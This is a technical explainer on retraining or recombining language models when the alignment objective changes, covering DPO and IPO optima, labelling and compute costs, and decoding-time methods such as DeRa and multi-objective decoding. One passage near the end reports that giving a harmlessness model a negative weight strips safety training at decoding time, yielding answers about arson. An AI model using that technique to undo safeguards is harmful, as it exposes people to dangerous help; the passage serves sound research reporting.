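| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.172, 0.338, 0.561 | 0.193, 0.266, 0.541 |

The optimal policy differs between the rows even though everyone's preferences are the same. When B and C are mostly compared with A, both usually win, so the labels give less reason to favour C over B. The ranking stays the same, as it always does when a single Bradley–Terry reward produces all the preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves this for the Borda score, which is the same quantity as IPO's win probability.

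DPO would have the same optimum in all three rows if the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and the policy could represent any distribution, but both conditions often fail.

People disagree, so their pooled labels generally do not follow a single Bradley–Terry reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO then ranks responses by their Borda score instead of by the average reward across users, even with unlimited labels for every possible pair. In one of its examples, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's ranking of the other two.

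A language model also has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the closest reward the network can represent, and that the number of labels on each pair determines what counts as closest.

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ to match them. With β = 10, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97, even though the labels are plentiful and correct. RLHF's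 exact optimum could not have a lower average reward than the starting policy.

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. Gopalan and colleagues also propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds auxiliary variables to the loss to allow for what the network can't represent. In their language-model tests, it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

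### Pooling two datasets

A developer who wants to balance two objectives might label one set of pairs for each objective and train on both sets together. Under DPO, this does not produce the policy that is optimal for the average of the two rewards.

Suppose 90% of the labels for correctness favour response y over y′, and the labels for brevity are split evenly. The reward gaps are the log-odds of these proportions, 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. Pooling equal numbers of each label gives 70% in favour of y, so DPO fits a reward gap of 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. The policy will therefore favour y less than it would if trained on the average reward.

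With unequal weights, pooling can reverse the ranking. If two-thirds of the labels come from a dataset where 30% favour y and one-third from a dataset where 88% do, 49.3% of the pooled labels favour y. DPO on the pooled data therefore ranks y′ slightly higher, whereas the weighted average of the two datasets' log-odds is 0.10, which slightly favours y.

The same thing happens to a single reward model trained on the pooled labels. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model have the same optimum, even when preferences do not follow that model, as long as the loss has a finite minimum. An RLHF developer can instead train two reward models and add their scores. A DPO developer can get the same effect by using the summed scores for each response to set the label probabilities.

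IPO's loss does average correctly. If a fraction q of the labels favour y, the average target for h(y,y′) is (q − 0.5)/τ. The two datasets in the first example have targets of 0.4/τ and 0. These average 0.2/τ, which is also the target for the pooled fraction of 0.7. An IPO developer can therefore change the weights between objectives by changing the proportion of labels from each dataset. This works only if the datasets compare the same kinds of response, because otherwise changing the proportions also changes μ.

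### New labels or new responses

Relabelling is enough when the old pairs already differ in the way the developer cares about. If users turn out to want shorter answers, a program can relabel most existing pairs by counting words, because one response is usually longer than the other. Relabelling would help much less if the developer wanted fresh wording from Ziegler and colleagues' news summariser, which mostly copied sentences, because a dataset of its outputs would contain very few examples of fresh wording to prefer.

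The loss does not constrain the probabilities of responses that are missing from the data. If the three-answer dataset compares only A with B, DPO requires B to be 1.63 times as likely as A, but C can have any probability below 1. The policies (0.380, 0.620, 0) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) fit the labels equally well, although the first never answers C and the second does so 90% of the time. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO and show that the optimum is unique only when μ covers the same responses as the reference. With a real network, the probability of a missing response depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalizes.

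Even for responses in the data, the loss controls only how likely the two responses in a pair are relative to each other. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that these methods can make both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, some of which may not be in the dataset. Calandriello and colleagues point out that a policy can have a low loss on offline data while favouring bad responses outside it.

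Responses from another model can still be useful. Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO policy for summarisation on human preferences between summaries from a different but similarly trained model. With GPT-4 as judge, the policy beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The responses in their dialogue data came from an unknown model, so they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference, which brought the reference closer to the data.

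*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the range and quality of the sampled responses affect which policies DPO can reach and how quickly it converges. Frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal. This is a reason to collect new responses when the old ones are all poor by the new standard, even if some are better than others.

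The alternative is on-policy data, meaning pairs sampled from the current policy or a recent checkpoint. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains why repeated rounds can help. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy gives more probability to the responses that matter for the target, so the next batch contains better evidence and reduces the error. But someone or something has to label each new batch. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that requires less labeling, in which developers generate one batch before they start or resume training and mix it with the old pairs.

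### Choosing the reference policy

The same preference pairs can produce quite different models depending on the reference model and β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, on about 64,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length.

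| KL coefficient β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Degenerate output |

The best values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 the models' developers had used, but values slightly below the best ones did harm. A developer who changes the labels may have to search for the best value again.

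With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of the trained Mistral model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the better response a higher probability in only 49.5% of them. With β = 0.01, the latter figure was 60.5%. The implicit reward and the policy can rank responses differently because the policy's probabilities combine the implicit reward with the reference model's probabilities. In the three-answer example with β = 2, the optimum still gives A slightly more probability than B, although B has the higher reward.

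Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference with stronger models while keeping the labels the same. Mistral-7B scored 16.3% when the reference was its own starting point, 20.3% when it was a later instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and only 15.4% when it was the much stronger Llama-3-70B. Tulu-2-7B, which is based on Llama 2, improved slightly to 11.2% with the Llama reference but fell to 7.9% with the Mistral one, below its score before DPO. The team suggests that the reference has to be similar to the model in training, so a better reference model is not necessarily a reason to rerun DPO. The study covers only two models of one size and a single benchmark, so it gives little guidance on how similar the reference must be.

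Removing the reference from the loss gave worse results. The best Mistral model trained this way scored 12.8%, and its answers averaged about twice the length of the best DPO model's.

### Training too long on fixed pairs

Shi and colleagues trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter models with DPO, IPO and a third offline method, trying six settings for each. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of other language models. A larger margin between the probabilities of the better and worse responses did not reliably mean better answers. On one dataset, the DPO and IPO runs with excessively large margins got worse after about 1,000 steps.

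IPO's finite target is therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation, and a falling loss on the old pairs doesn't reliably show when to stop training. Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs, falling entropy among the ten most likely next tokens and a fall in those tokens' total probability. Both are easy to monitor and need no new labels, but they can't show whether the existing labels still represent the right objective.

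### Online IPO and Nash-MD

Calandriello and colleagues remove IPO's dependence on an old set of comparison responses. In online IPO, the current policy writes both responses to each prompt, a trained preference model estimates the probability that each would win, and the policy takes a step on the usual IPO loss. The comparison distribution μ is now the policy itself, so training stops moving when

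π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats π)/τ) / Z

The policy appears on both sides of the equation. In the three-answer example with τ = 0.2, the solution is about (0.181, 0.276, 0.543). It depends on the preferences, the reference policy and τ, but not on which responses were previously collected.

This solution is also the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is its win rate against the other, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus τ times its opponent's. At the equilibrium, neither policy can raise its payoff by changing alone. An earlier method, Nash-MD, uses reinforcement learning to search for such an equilibrium, with a mixture of the current policy and the reference as the opponent. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO has the same average update, up to a constant factor, as Nash-MD with self-play, where the mixture contains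 none of the reference. They also introduce IPO-MD, which samples both responses from the mixture. It settles at the same policy as Nash-MD with the same mixture, although their updates differ.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ordinary RLHF optimum is still a stationary point of online DPO. When a prompt has only two possible answers, online DPO and online IPO settle at the same policy only if people have no preference between the two answers.

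The team compared the online methods on summarisation, using a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as judge. Online IPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons with online DPO's, 62% with Nash-MD's and 79% with those from ordinary reinforcement learning. IPO-MD did about as well as online IPO. The 79% figure is probably too high, because the team fixed the reinforcement learning baseline early and then chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well they did against it.

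Online sampling also reintroduces a separate preference model, so when the objective changes, a developer can replace that model and train the policy again, as with PPO.

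## What does retraining cost in compute and labels?

The policy needs another training run whether the new objective comes as a reward model or as relabelled pairs, and that run takes computing time, labels and tests. One DPO run on a model of about 8 billion parameters costs a few hundred dollars in computing, but new human labels for it could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning answers can take more than a hundred times as much computing as DPO on the same model.

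### Counting operations

For a network with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses the same figures to count its training compute. The count below ignores the prompts and the extra work of attention, which grows with the length of the text.

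Suppose that the reward model and the value network are the same size as the policy, and that each answer serves for one update.

| Work per response token | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the token | 2N | – |
| Reference policy computes its probability | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model reads it | 2N | – |
| Value network makes its prediction | 2N | – |
| Policy trains on it | 6N | 6N |
| Value network trains on it | 6N | – |
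| Total | 20N | 8N |

For an 8-billion-parameter model, 100,000 prompts and 1,000-token responses, PPO processes 100 million response tokens, which takes 20 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. DPO needs two responses per prompt, or 200 million tokens, which takes 8 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The totals are close but depend on the assumptions. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, which would raise PPO's compute to 56N operations per token, or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in this example. Training a new reward model on 100,000 pairs of the same length adds about 10¹⁹ operations. GRPO with a programmed reward and no reference policy takes only 8N operations per token, but generating eight answers to each prompt brings the total in this example to 5.1 × 10¹⁹.

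Rerunning DPO takes less compute when only the labels change. The reference policy's probabilities for the old responses stay the same, so a developer who saved them needs 6N FLOPs per token for the next run instead of 8N, where N is the number of model parameters.

### Why generation makes PPO slower

Generating the answers accounts for a tenth of PPO's operations in this count, but it usually takes most of the time. During training, the network processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but it has to generate them one at a time. The chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle most of the time.

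*Olmo 3* reports a benchmark of its reinforcement learning system in which generation used 43% of the chips' memory bandwidth but only 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Pretraining used 41% to 43% of arithmetic capacity.

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Generation in the PPO example takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take one chip 44 hours at 1% of that speed. The example's other operations would take 10 hours at 40%. Generation would therefore take about four-fifths of the time, though it accounts for only a tenth of the operations. The 1% figure comes from older A100 chips and answers of up to 32,000 tokens, and a system that writes short answers may run at a higher percentage.

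Real runs show a similar imbalance. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that generation took 81% of each training step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and delayed the rest. In an earlier stage of the project that used much less compute, generation took only 37% and 23% of the time.

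In one of the main *Olmo 3* runs, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125. The two steps ran at the same time on separate machines, so the training machines sat idle for about three-quarters of the run. Better software cut the time for a 7-billion-parameter run from about 15 days to 6, with similar results.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how much compute generation takes. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, the same sampling procedure took 1.6 GPU-hours with Qwen3-8B and 9.9 with the slightly smaller Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

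### Reported training costs

The most detailed public accounts cover DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not PPO with a learned reward model and a value network. For *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes many times on two preference datasets. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates the cost of DPO with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the hours for every stage of *Olmo 3*, which has an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons at length first. The dollar figures below use the *Olmo 3* team's price of $2 per H100-hour.

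| Run | Source | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8B, 258,622 pairs | Mahadik and colleagues | 105 | $210 |
| DPO, 8B, 60,000 pairs | Mahadik and colleagues | 19 | $38 |
| DPO with LoRA, three passes | *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 33 | $65 |
| DPO, 7B Instruct | Morrison and colleagues | 225 | $450 |
| DPO, 32B Instruct | Morrison and colleagues | 775 | $1,550 |
| DPO, 32B Think | Morrison and colleagues | 661 | $1,320 |
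| Reinforcement learning, 7B Instruct | Morrison and colleagues | 3,777 | $7,600 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B Instruct | Morrison and colleagues | 5,706 | $11,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B Think | Morrison and colleagues | 95,900 | $192,000 |

The first two rows, which are averages over 15 and 9 runs, come to 31 to 41 hours per 100,000 pairs. The count above gives about 9 hours if the chips run at 40% of capacity. Prompts and differences in response length may explain part of the gap, but the chips were probably also less busy than in pretraining. Because of this gap, the count is better for comparing methods than for setting a budget.

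The figure in the last row is so large because the Think model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. *CantoneseLLM v2* shows the same pattern at a smaller scale. Its main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, not counting failed attempts, while continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327.

All of this is small next to pretraining, which a change of objective does not require anyone to repeat. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. DPO for the Instruct version took 0.07% of that, and reinforcement learning for the Think version took 9%. In 2022, OpenAI put PPO training for the largest InstructGPT model at 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, or 1.6%. (A petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the PPO example above comes to 0.19.)

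### The price of preference labels

*Olmo 3* introduces a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, built for its Instruct models (first row of the table). UltraFeedback, an older dataset, has about 61,000 (second row). Both would be expensive to label by hand.

Reading time gives a rough estimate of what a human comparison costs. Two 1,000-token responses total about 1,500 words, which might take six minutes to read and compare. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, one label costs $1.50, excluding recruitment, annotator training and checks. Labeling 100,000 pairs would therefore cost $150,000, while a DPO run would cost $60 to $80 at the rates Mahadik and colleagues recorded. Shorter responses would cost less to label, but the labels would still cost far more than the run.

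AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. A judge model with 32 billion parameters needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations to process two 1,000-token responses. An H100 at 40% of capacity does that in a third of a second, so relabelling 100,000 pairs would take about 9 hours and cost less than $20. Labelling costs more if the judge generates its reasoning before the verdict, because generating text is slower than processing existing text.

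Many of the preference pairs in *Olmo 3* needed no judge. The team took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, assuming the larger model's answer is better. This works for general quality but not for a specific new rule, since the larger model's answer isn't reliably the shorter or more cautious one. For other pairs, the team used a GPT judge. The team's first attempts with a newer judge and newer models writing the responses didn't improve performance and even hurt it, so labels that are easy to generate can still require experiments that use a lot of compute.

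A changed guideline rarely affects every label. About 27,000 of the prompts in the *Olmo 3* preference data, or 10%, come from safety datasets. If a developer rewrote the rules on refusing harmful requests, those would be the first pairs to check, and people could relabel them for about $40,000 at $1.50 each. A decision to favour shorter answers could affect any pair, but it needs no human labels. Relabelling costs the most when a change affects many pairs and only people can judge them.

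Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, call large-scale re-annotation "economically prohibitive" and propose sorting the old preference pairs into those to reverse, drop or keep. By the estimates here, that description fits a small laboratory relabelling a whole dataset by hand, but not relabelling one category or using an AI judge that applies the new guideline well.

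### Changing rules instead of labels

In PPO, a developer can also write part of the reward as explicit rules. OpenAI researchers did this for safety in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They broke the desired behaviour into short statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it is judgmental towards the user. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a small linear model combines those estimates into a score, which PPO adds to the score from an ordinary reward model. If the developer later decides that refusals should not apologise, it can edit the rules and refit the linear model's few weights instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

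Later work applies the same idea outside safety. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Each rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a judge model scores answers against it to produce the reward.

Scoring answers with rules reduces the labeling needed but not the training, because the policy has to learn the new reward either way. The rules can take almost no time to apply. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 training steps. A judge model takes longer because it has to process every answer.

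Explicit rules cover only what their writers anticipated. When the *Olmo 3* team trained a model only on instructions that a program can check, such as formatting requirements, its score on those instructions rose but its score on the AlpacaEval chat test fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat answers scored by a judge model, prevented this drop. A developer who edits one rule should therefore keep the rest of the reward during retraining.

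### Learning more from each label

If a new objective needs fresh comparisons, choosing them carefully can reduce the number. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, using fewer than 20,000 labels, matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000.

The ordinary version collects all its comparisons before training, while the new method updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model estimates which response would win in each possible pair, and the method collects a label for the pair where the estimates vary most. For a question about a comment's sentiment, it selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead of "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair whose label would have taught the model little.

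The policy becomes more likely to give a response if the reward model predicts the response will win more than half the time, and less likely otherwise. A KL penalty holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a number of batches, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and no human labelers. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labelers' choices, with randomness that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the same simulator judged the results. Real labelers are inconsistent in less regular ways and may find the most informative pairs the hardest to judge, so they could reduce the saving in labels. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but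 that figure extrapolates fitted curves well beyond the data.

The method uses more compute per label because the policy writes 32 responses for every comparison that gets labeled (half of them are used only to train the policy). With 1,000-token responses and generation at 1% of an H100's capacity, that adds about 3 cents per label. If a human label costs $1.50, using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 saves $270,000 in labeling and adds about $640 in generation costs. However, labelers would have to be available while the model trains, and this design doesn't use the old comparisons.

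### Searching for the settings again

Developers rarely get a good model from a single run. According to Morrison and colleagues, experiments and failed runs for *Olmo 3* took 91% to 93% of the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning and 97% of those spent on DPO, or about 34 hours for each hour of final DPO training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a general range of 10 to 100 times as much compute for developing a recipe as for the final runs.

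Changing the objective doesn't mean repeating all of this work, because the software and most of the recipe still apply, but the learning rate and β may need a new search. Mahadik and colleagues tested nine combinations of the two on two preference datasets, starting from the same supervised models. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the same combination was best on both datasets. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best combination on the first dataset was the worst on the second.

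Bad settings can waste a whole training run. In the 4-billion-parameter experiments, the best combination of settings would beat the worst in about 85% of comparisons, and the worst combinations left the model worse than before training. The study ran each combination only once and compared only two datasets, which differ in both prompts and responses. Relabelling a tenth of the pairs would probably change the best settings less than switching datasets would.

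Developers can stop training most candidates early. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the candidates already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. Training nine 8-billion-parameter candidates to that point and finishing only the best one would take about 360 H100-hours and cost about $720, compared with $1,900 for nine full runs. The correlation was lowest for the largest model, so a developer at that scale might finish the top two or three.

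### Testing the new weights

Comparing candidates by their loss on held-out preference pairs takes little compute, but Mahadik and colleagues found it unreliable. Picking the lowest loss gave an average of 0.53 over all their benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best combination and 1 the worst. Developers therefore have to generate and judge answers from each serious candidate. Evaluation, including tests of intermediate checkpoints and a second judge model, took 29% of the total compute in that study. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, testing one model on four tasks took 36 to 44 hours on an H100, longer than the estimated 33 hours for training it with DPO.

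The tests also have to cover abilities that nobody meant to change. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3.1 Instruct* model's AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7 but lowered its average on safety tests from 92.1 to 88.9. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9, while its AlpacaEval score fell to 59.8.

People also have to repeat their attempts to provoke harmful answers from a widely used model, and GPU-hours don't include this staff time. Methods that change the output without changing the weights need the same testing, because users would otherwise receive untested answers.

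## Which new objectives can be met by combining models already trained?

If training reached the KL-regularised optimum, the log-ratio of the trained policy to its reference model equals the reward it was optimised for divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer who has kept both models can therefore rescale that reward, add it to other rewards or use it with a different reference model, and generate answers from the result without updating any weights.

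### Changes that leave the optimum where it was

Adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimum, so it needs no action. For example, if a company decides that medical questions matter more and adds 3 points to every answer to them, the optimum stays the same. Multiplying the scores on medical prompts by 3 does change the optimum, because it is equivalent to dividing β by 3 on those prompts.

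Changing the rewards can move the optimum even if the ranking of the answers stays the same. Squaring the rewards (0, 1, 2) gives (0, 1, 4), which leaves the order of A, B and C unchanged. With β = 1, the optimum moves from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.041, 0.067, 0.892).

A developer can check with little compute whether an edit to the reward moves the optimum. They sample several responses to each of many prompts, score them with the old and new rewards, and subtract each prompt's average from both sets of scores. If the centred scores match, the optimum hasn't moved, at least as far as those responses show. If the new centred scores are a constant multiple of the old ones, multiplying β by the same constant restores the old optimum. Hamidieh and colleagues centre scores this way before comparing rewards.

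### A different KL coefficient

Suppose that a developer has trained a policy π\* with coefficient β and now wants the optimum for β/λ, so that λ = 2 halves the coefficient and λ = 0.5 doubles it. The new optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r(y)/β). The factor exp(r(y)/β) is π\*(y)/π_ref(y) times a constant, so the reward drops out:

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ = π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π\*(y)^λ

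In the three-answer example, halving β means squaring each trained probability and dividing by the reference probability:

- A: 0.179² / 0.5 ≈ 0.064
- B: 0.292² / 0.3 ≈ 0.284
- C: 0.529² / 0.2 ≈ 1.400

Dividing by their sum gives (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), the optimum for β = 0.5.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* applies the same rule to each token, using a method called DeRa. Both models process the text so far and produce logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. DeRa multiplies the trained model's logits by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, adds the results, and samples the next token from the resulting probabilities.

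The DeRa team compared DeRa with models trained separately at each β. In a simple test, the reward was 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. DeRa and the separately trained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. In a more realistic test, the team trained a summariser at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to approximate six values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01, with PaLM 2 judging summaries of 1,000 posts. The DeRa results suggested that a β below 0.1 would produce better summaries, and results from the separately trained models confirmed this.

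DeRa matched the trained models less closely on how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected, and the gap widened as λ increased. Setting λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the trained model, which amplifies its training errors along with the intended changes. When asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything, the model added points of its own at λ = 0.011 and wrote a faithful paragraph at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray symbols.

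*DeRaDiff* extends the method to image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the reference model and the trained model each predict a Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image. Multiplying powers of two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so the combined prediction has an exact formula at each step. If the two predictions have the same variance, the new mean is (1 − λ) times the reference model's mean plus λ times the trained model's mean.

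The team trained the image generator SDXL at six coefficients from 500 to 10,000 and used each version to imitate those with larger coefficients, which keeps λ between 0 and 1. Across the 15 possible pairs, the average error in a learned measure of image quality was 0.00036, and the largest was 0.0011. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the average error was small compared with the differences between models, but the largest was not. Image quality got worse when λ rose well above 1.

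These results suggest training at the lowest β under consideration and using λ below 1 to reach the higher values. The lowest β shouldn't be so low that the policy learns to exploit the reward model, because lowering λ would then weaken the exploit without removing it.

### New weights between rewards

The same substitution works for several rewards. Suppose that policies π₁ and π₂ are optimal for rewards r₁ and r₂ with the same β and reference, and the new reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Replacing each exponentiated reward with a ratio of probabilities gives

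π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π₁(y)/π_ref(y)]^w₁ · [π₂(y)/π_ref(y)]^w₂

If the weights add up to one, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use this rule one token at a time and call the method multi-objective decoding (MOD).

In the three-answer example, a second reward r2 = (2, 0, 0) has the optimum (0.881, 0.072, 0.048) with β = 1. Weighting r1 and r2 equally gives the reward (1, 0.5, 1), and the table compares its optimum with two ways of combining the trained policies.

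| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for r1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Optimum for r2 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Optimum for the equal mix | 0.567 | 0.206 | 0.227 |
| Geometric mean, scaled to add up to one | 0.567 | 0.206 | 0.227 |
| Ordinary average | 0.530 | 0.182 | 0.288 |

The geometric mean is exact, while the ordinary average gives C too much probability. The difference in the objective is only 0.01 here, but it can be larger when the policies disagree more.

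For DPO, combining policies also avoids the distortion from pooling datasets. In the earlier example, training on the pooled labels produced a reward gap of 0.85 instead of the average, 1.10. Training a separate DPO policy on each dataset and taking the policies' geometric mean gives 1.10. The rule also applies to IPO, where it averages the win probabilities, as long as both datasets use the same comparison responses.

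This requires separate policies, and many developers will have only one, trained on a fixed mixture. In the tutoring example, the service first weighted correctness and brevity equally and then wanted weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The equal-weight policy can't be split into a correctness policy and a brevity policy, but the developer only needs to train one more policy, on correctness alone, because 0.4 times the equal mixture plus 0.6 times correctness gives the new weights.

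The exponents must also account for different KL coefficients. If policy i was trained at β_i and the new target uses β, the policy's exponent should be w_i·β_i/β. For an equal mix at β = 1, a policy for r2 trained at β = 0.5 gets an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because its log-ratio is twice as large as it would be at β = 1. The r1 policy, trained at β = 1, keeps 0.5, and the reference gets the remaining 0.25. Ignoring this adjustment gives too much influence to whichever policy had the weaker penalty.

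### How MOD compares with retraining

Shi and colleagues tested MOD on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with PPO retraining on each weighted reward and with Rewarded Soups, which averages the models' parameters. On summaries, with one policy for quality and another for faithfulness, MOD generally reached better combinations of the two scores than either alternative. On a chat task with policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it beat Rewarded Soups for every pair but did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness and humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups.

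MOD picked the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, which made it impossible to measure its KL divergence from the reference model. Higher reward scores may therefore come partly from a larger divergence, which retraining with a lower β could also have produced.

The team also combined three published models that differed in size and training method. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The other two were 13-billion-parameter DPO models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality.

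| Model or weights | Reasoning | Grade-school maths | Toxic output (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

Combining the three models raised the reasoning score above any single model's. But with equal weights, the coding score fell below each model's own score, even though one of them had specialised in coding. The formula doesn't guarantee anything here, because the three don't share a reference model and the coding model wasn't trained to optimise a KL-regularised reward. A developer who mixes models like these would have to test each set of weights.

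A weight can also be negative, which turns a reward into a penalty. The team trained one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then gave them weights of 5 and −4. The combined model scored −14.88 on harmlessness, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness model alone, and it enthusiastically answered a question about setting fire to a house. Anyone with a suitable second model and access to a safety-trained model's logits can therefore reverse some of the safety training without updating either model's parameters.

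### Averaging the weights

Rewarded Soups has a large practical advantage because the averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single model. However, the models it averages must have the same architecture and starting point, whereas MOD only requires models to share a set of tokens.

Averaging the models' weights usually gives a different result from multiplying their probabilities, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. The two methods agree when the models differ only in the final linear layer, which converts the network's internal state into logits. Shi and colleagues prove that, for KL-regularised policies in general, the optimum for a mixed reward may not lie anywhere between the trained models' weights, in which case no averaging proportions will produce it.

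Their example of how averaging can fail involves attention, which multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to decide which earlier tokens matter. Reversing the sign of both leaves every product unchanged, so two networks can behave identically while their query and key weights have opposite signs. Averaging those weights cancels them. Models trained briefly from the same starting point are unlikely to differ so drastically, and the theorem proves only that averaging can fail. The experiments give a better idea of how much performance averaging usually loses. DeRa's team also tried averaging weights to change β in Zephyr-7B, a DPO-trained chat model, and found that it worked but performed worse than combining logits.

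### Why the penalty matters

The product rule works because the KL penalty makes every reward difference visible in the trained probabilities. An example from Shi and colleagues shows what can happen without a penalty. There are four responses and two rewards:

| Response | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or ½ | Same as the first reward |
| 4 | ½ if response 3 gets 0, otherwise 0 | Same as the first reward |

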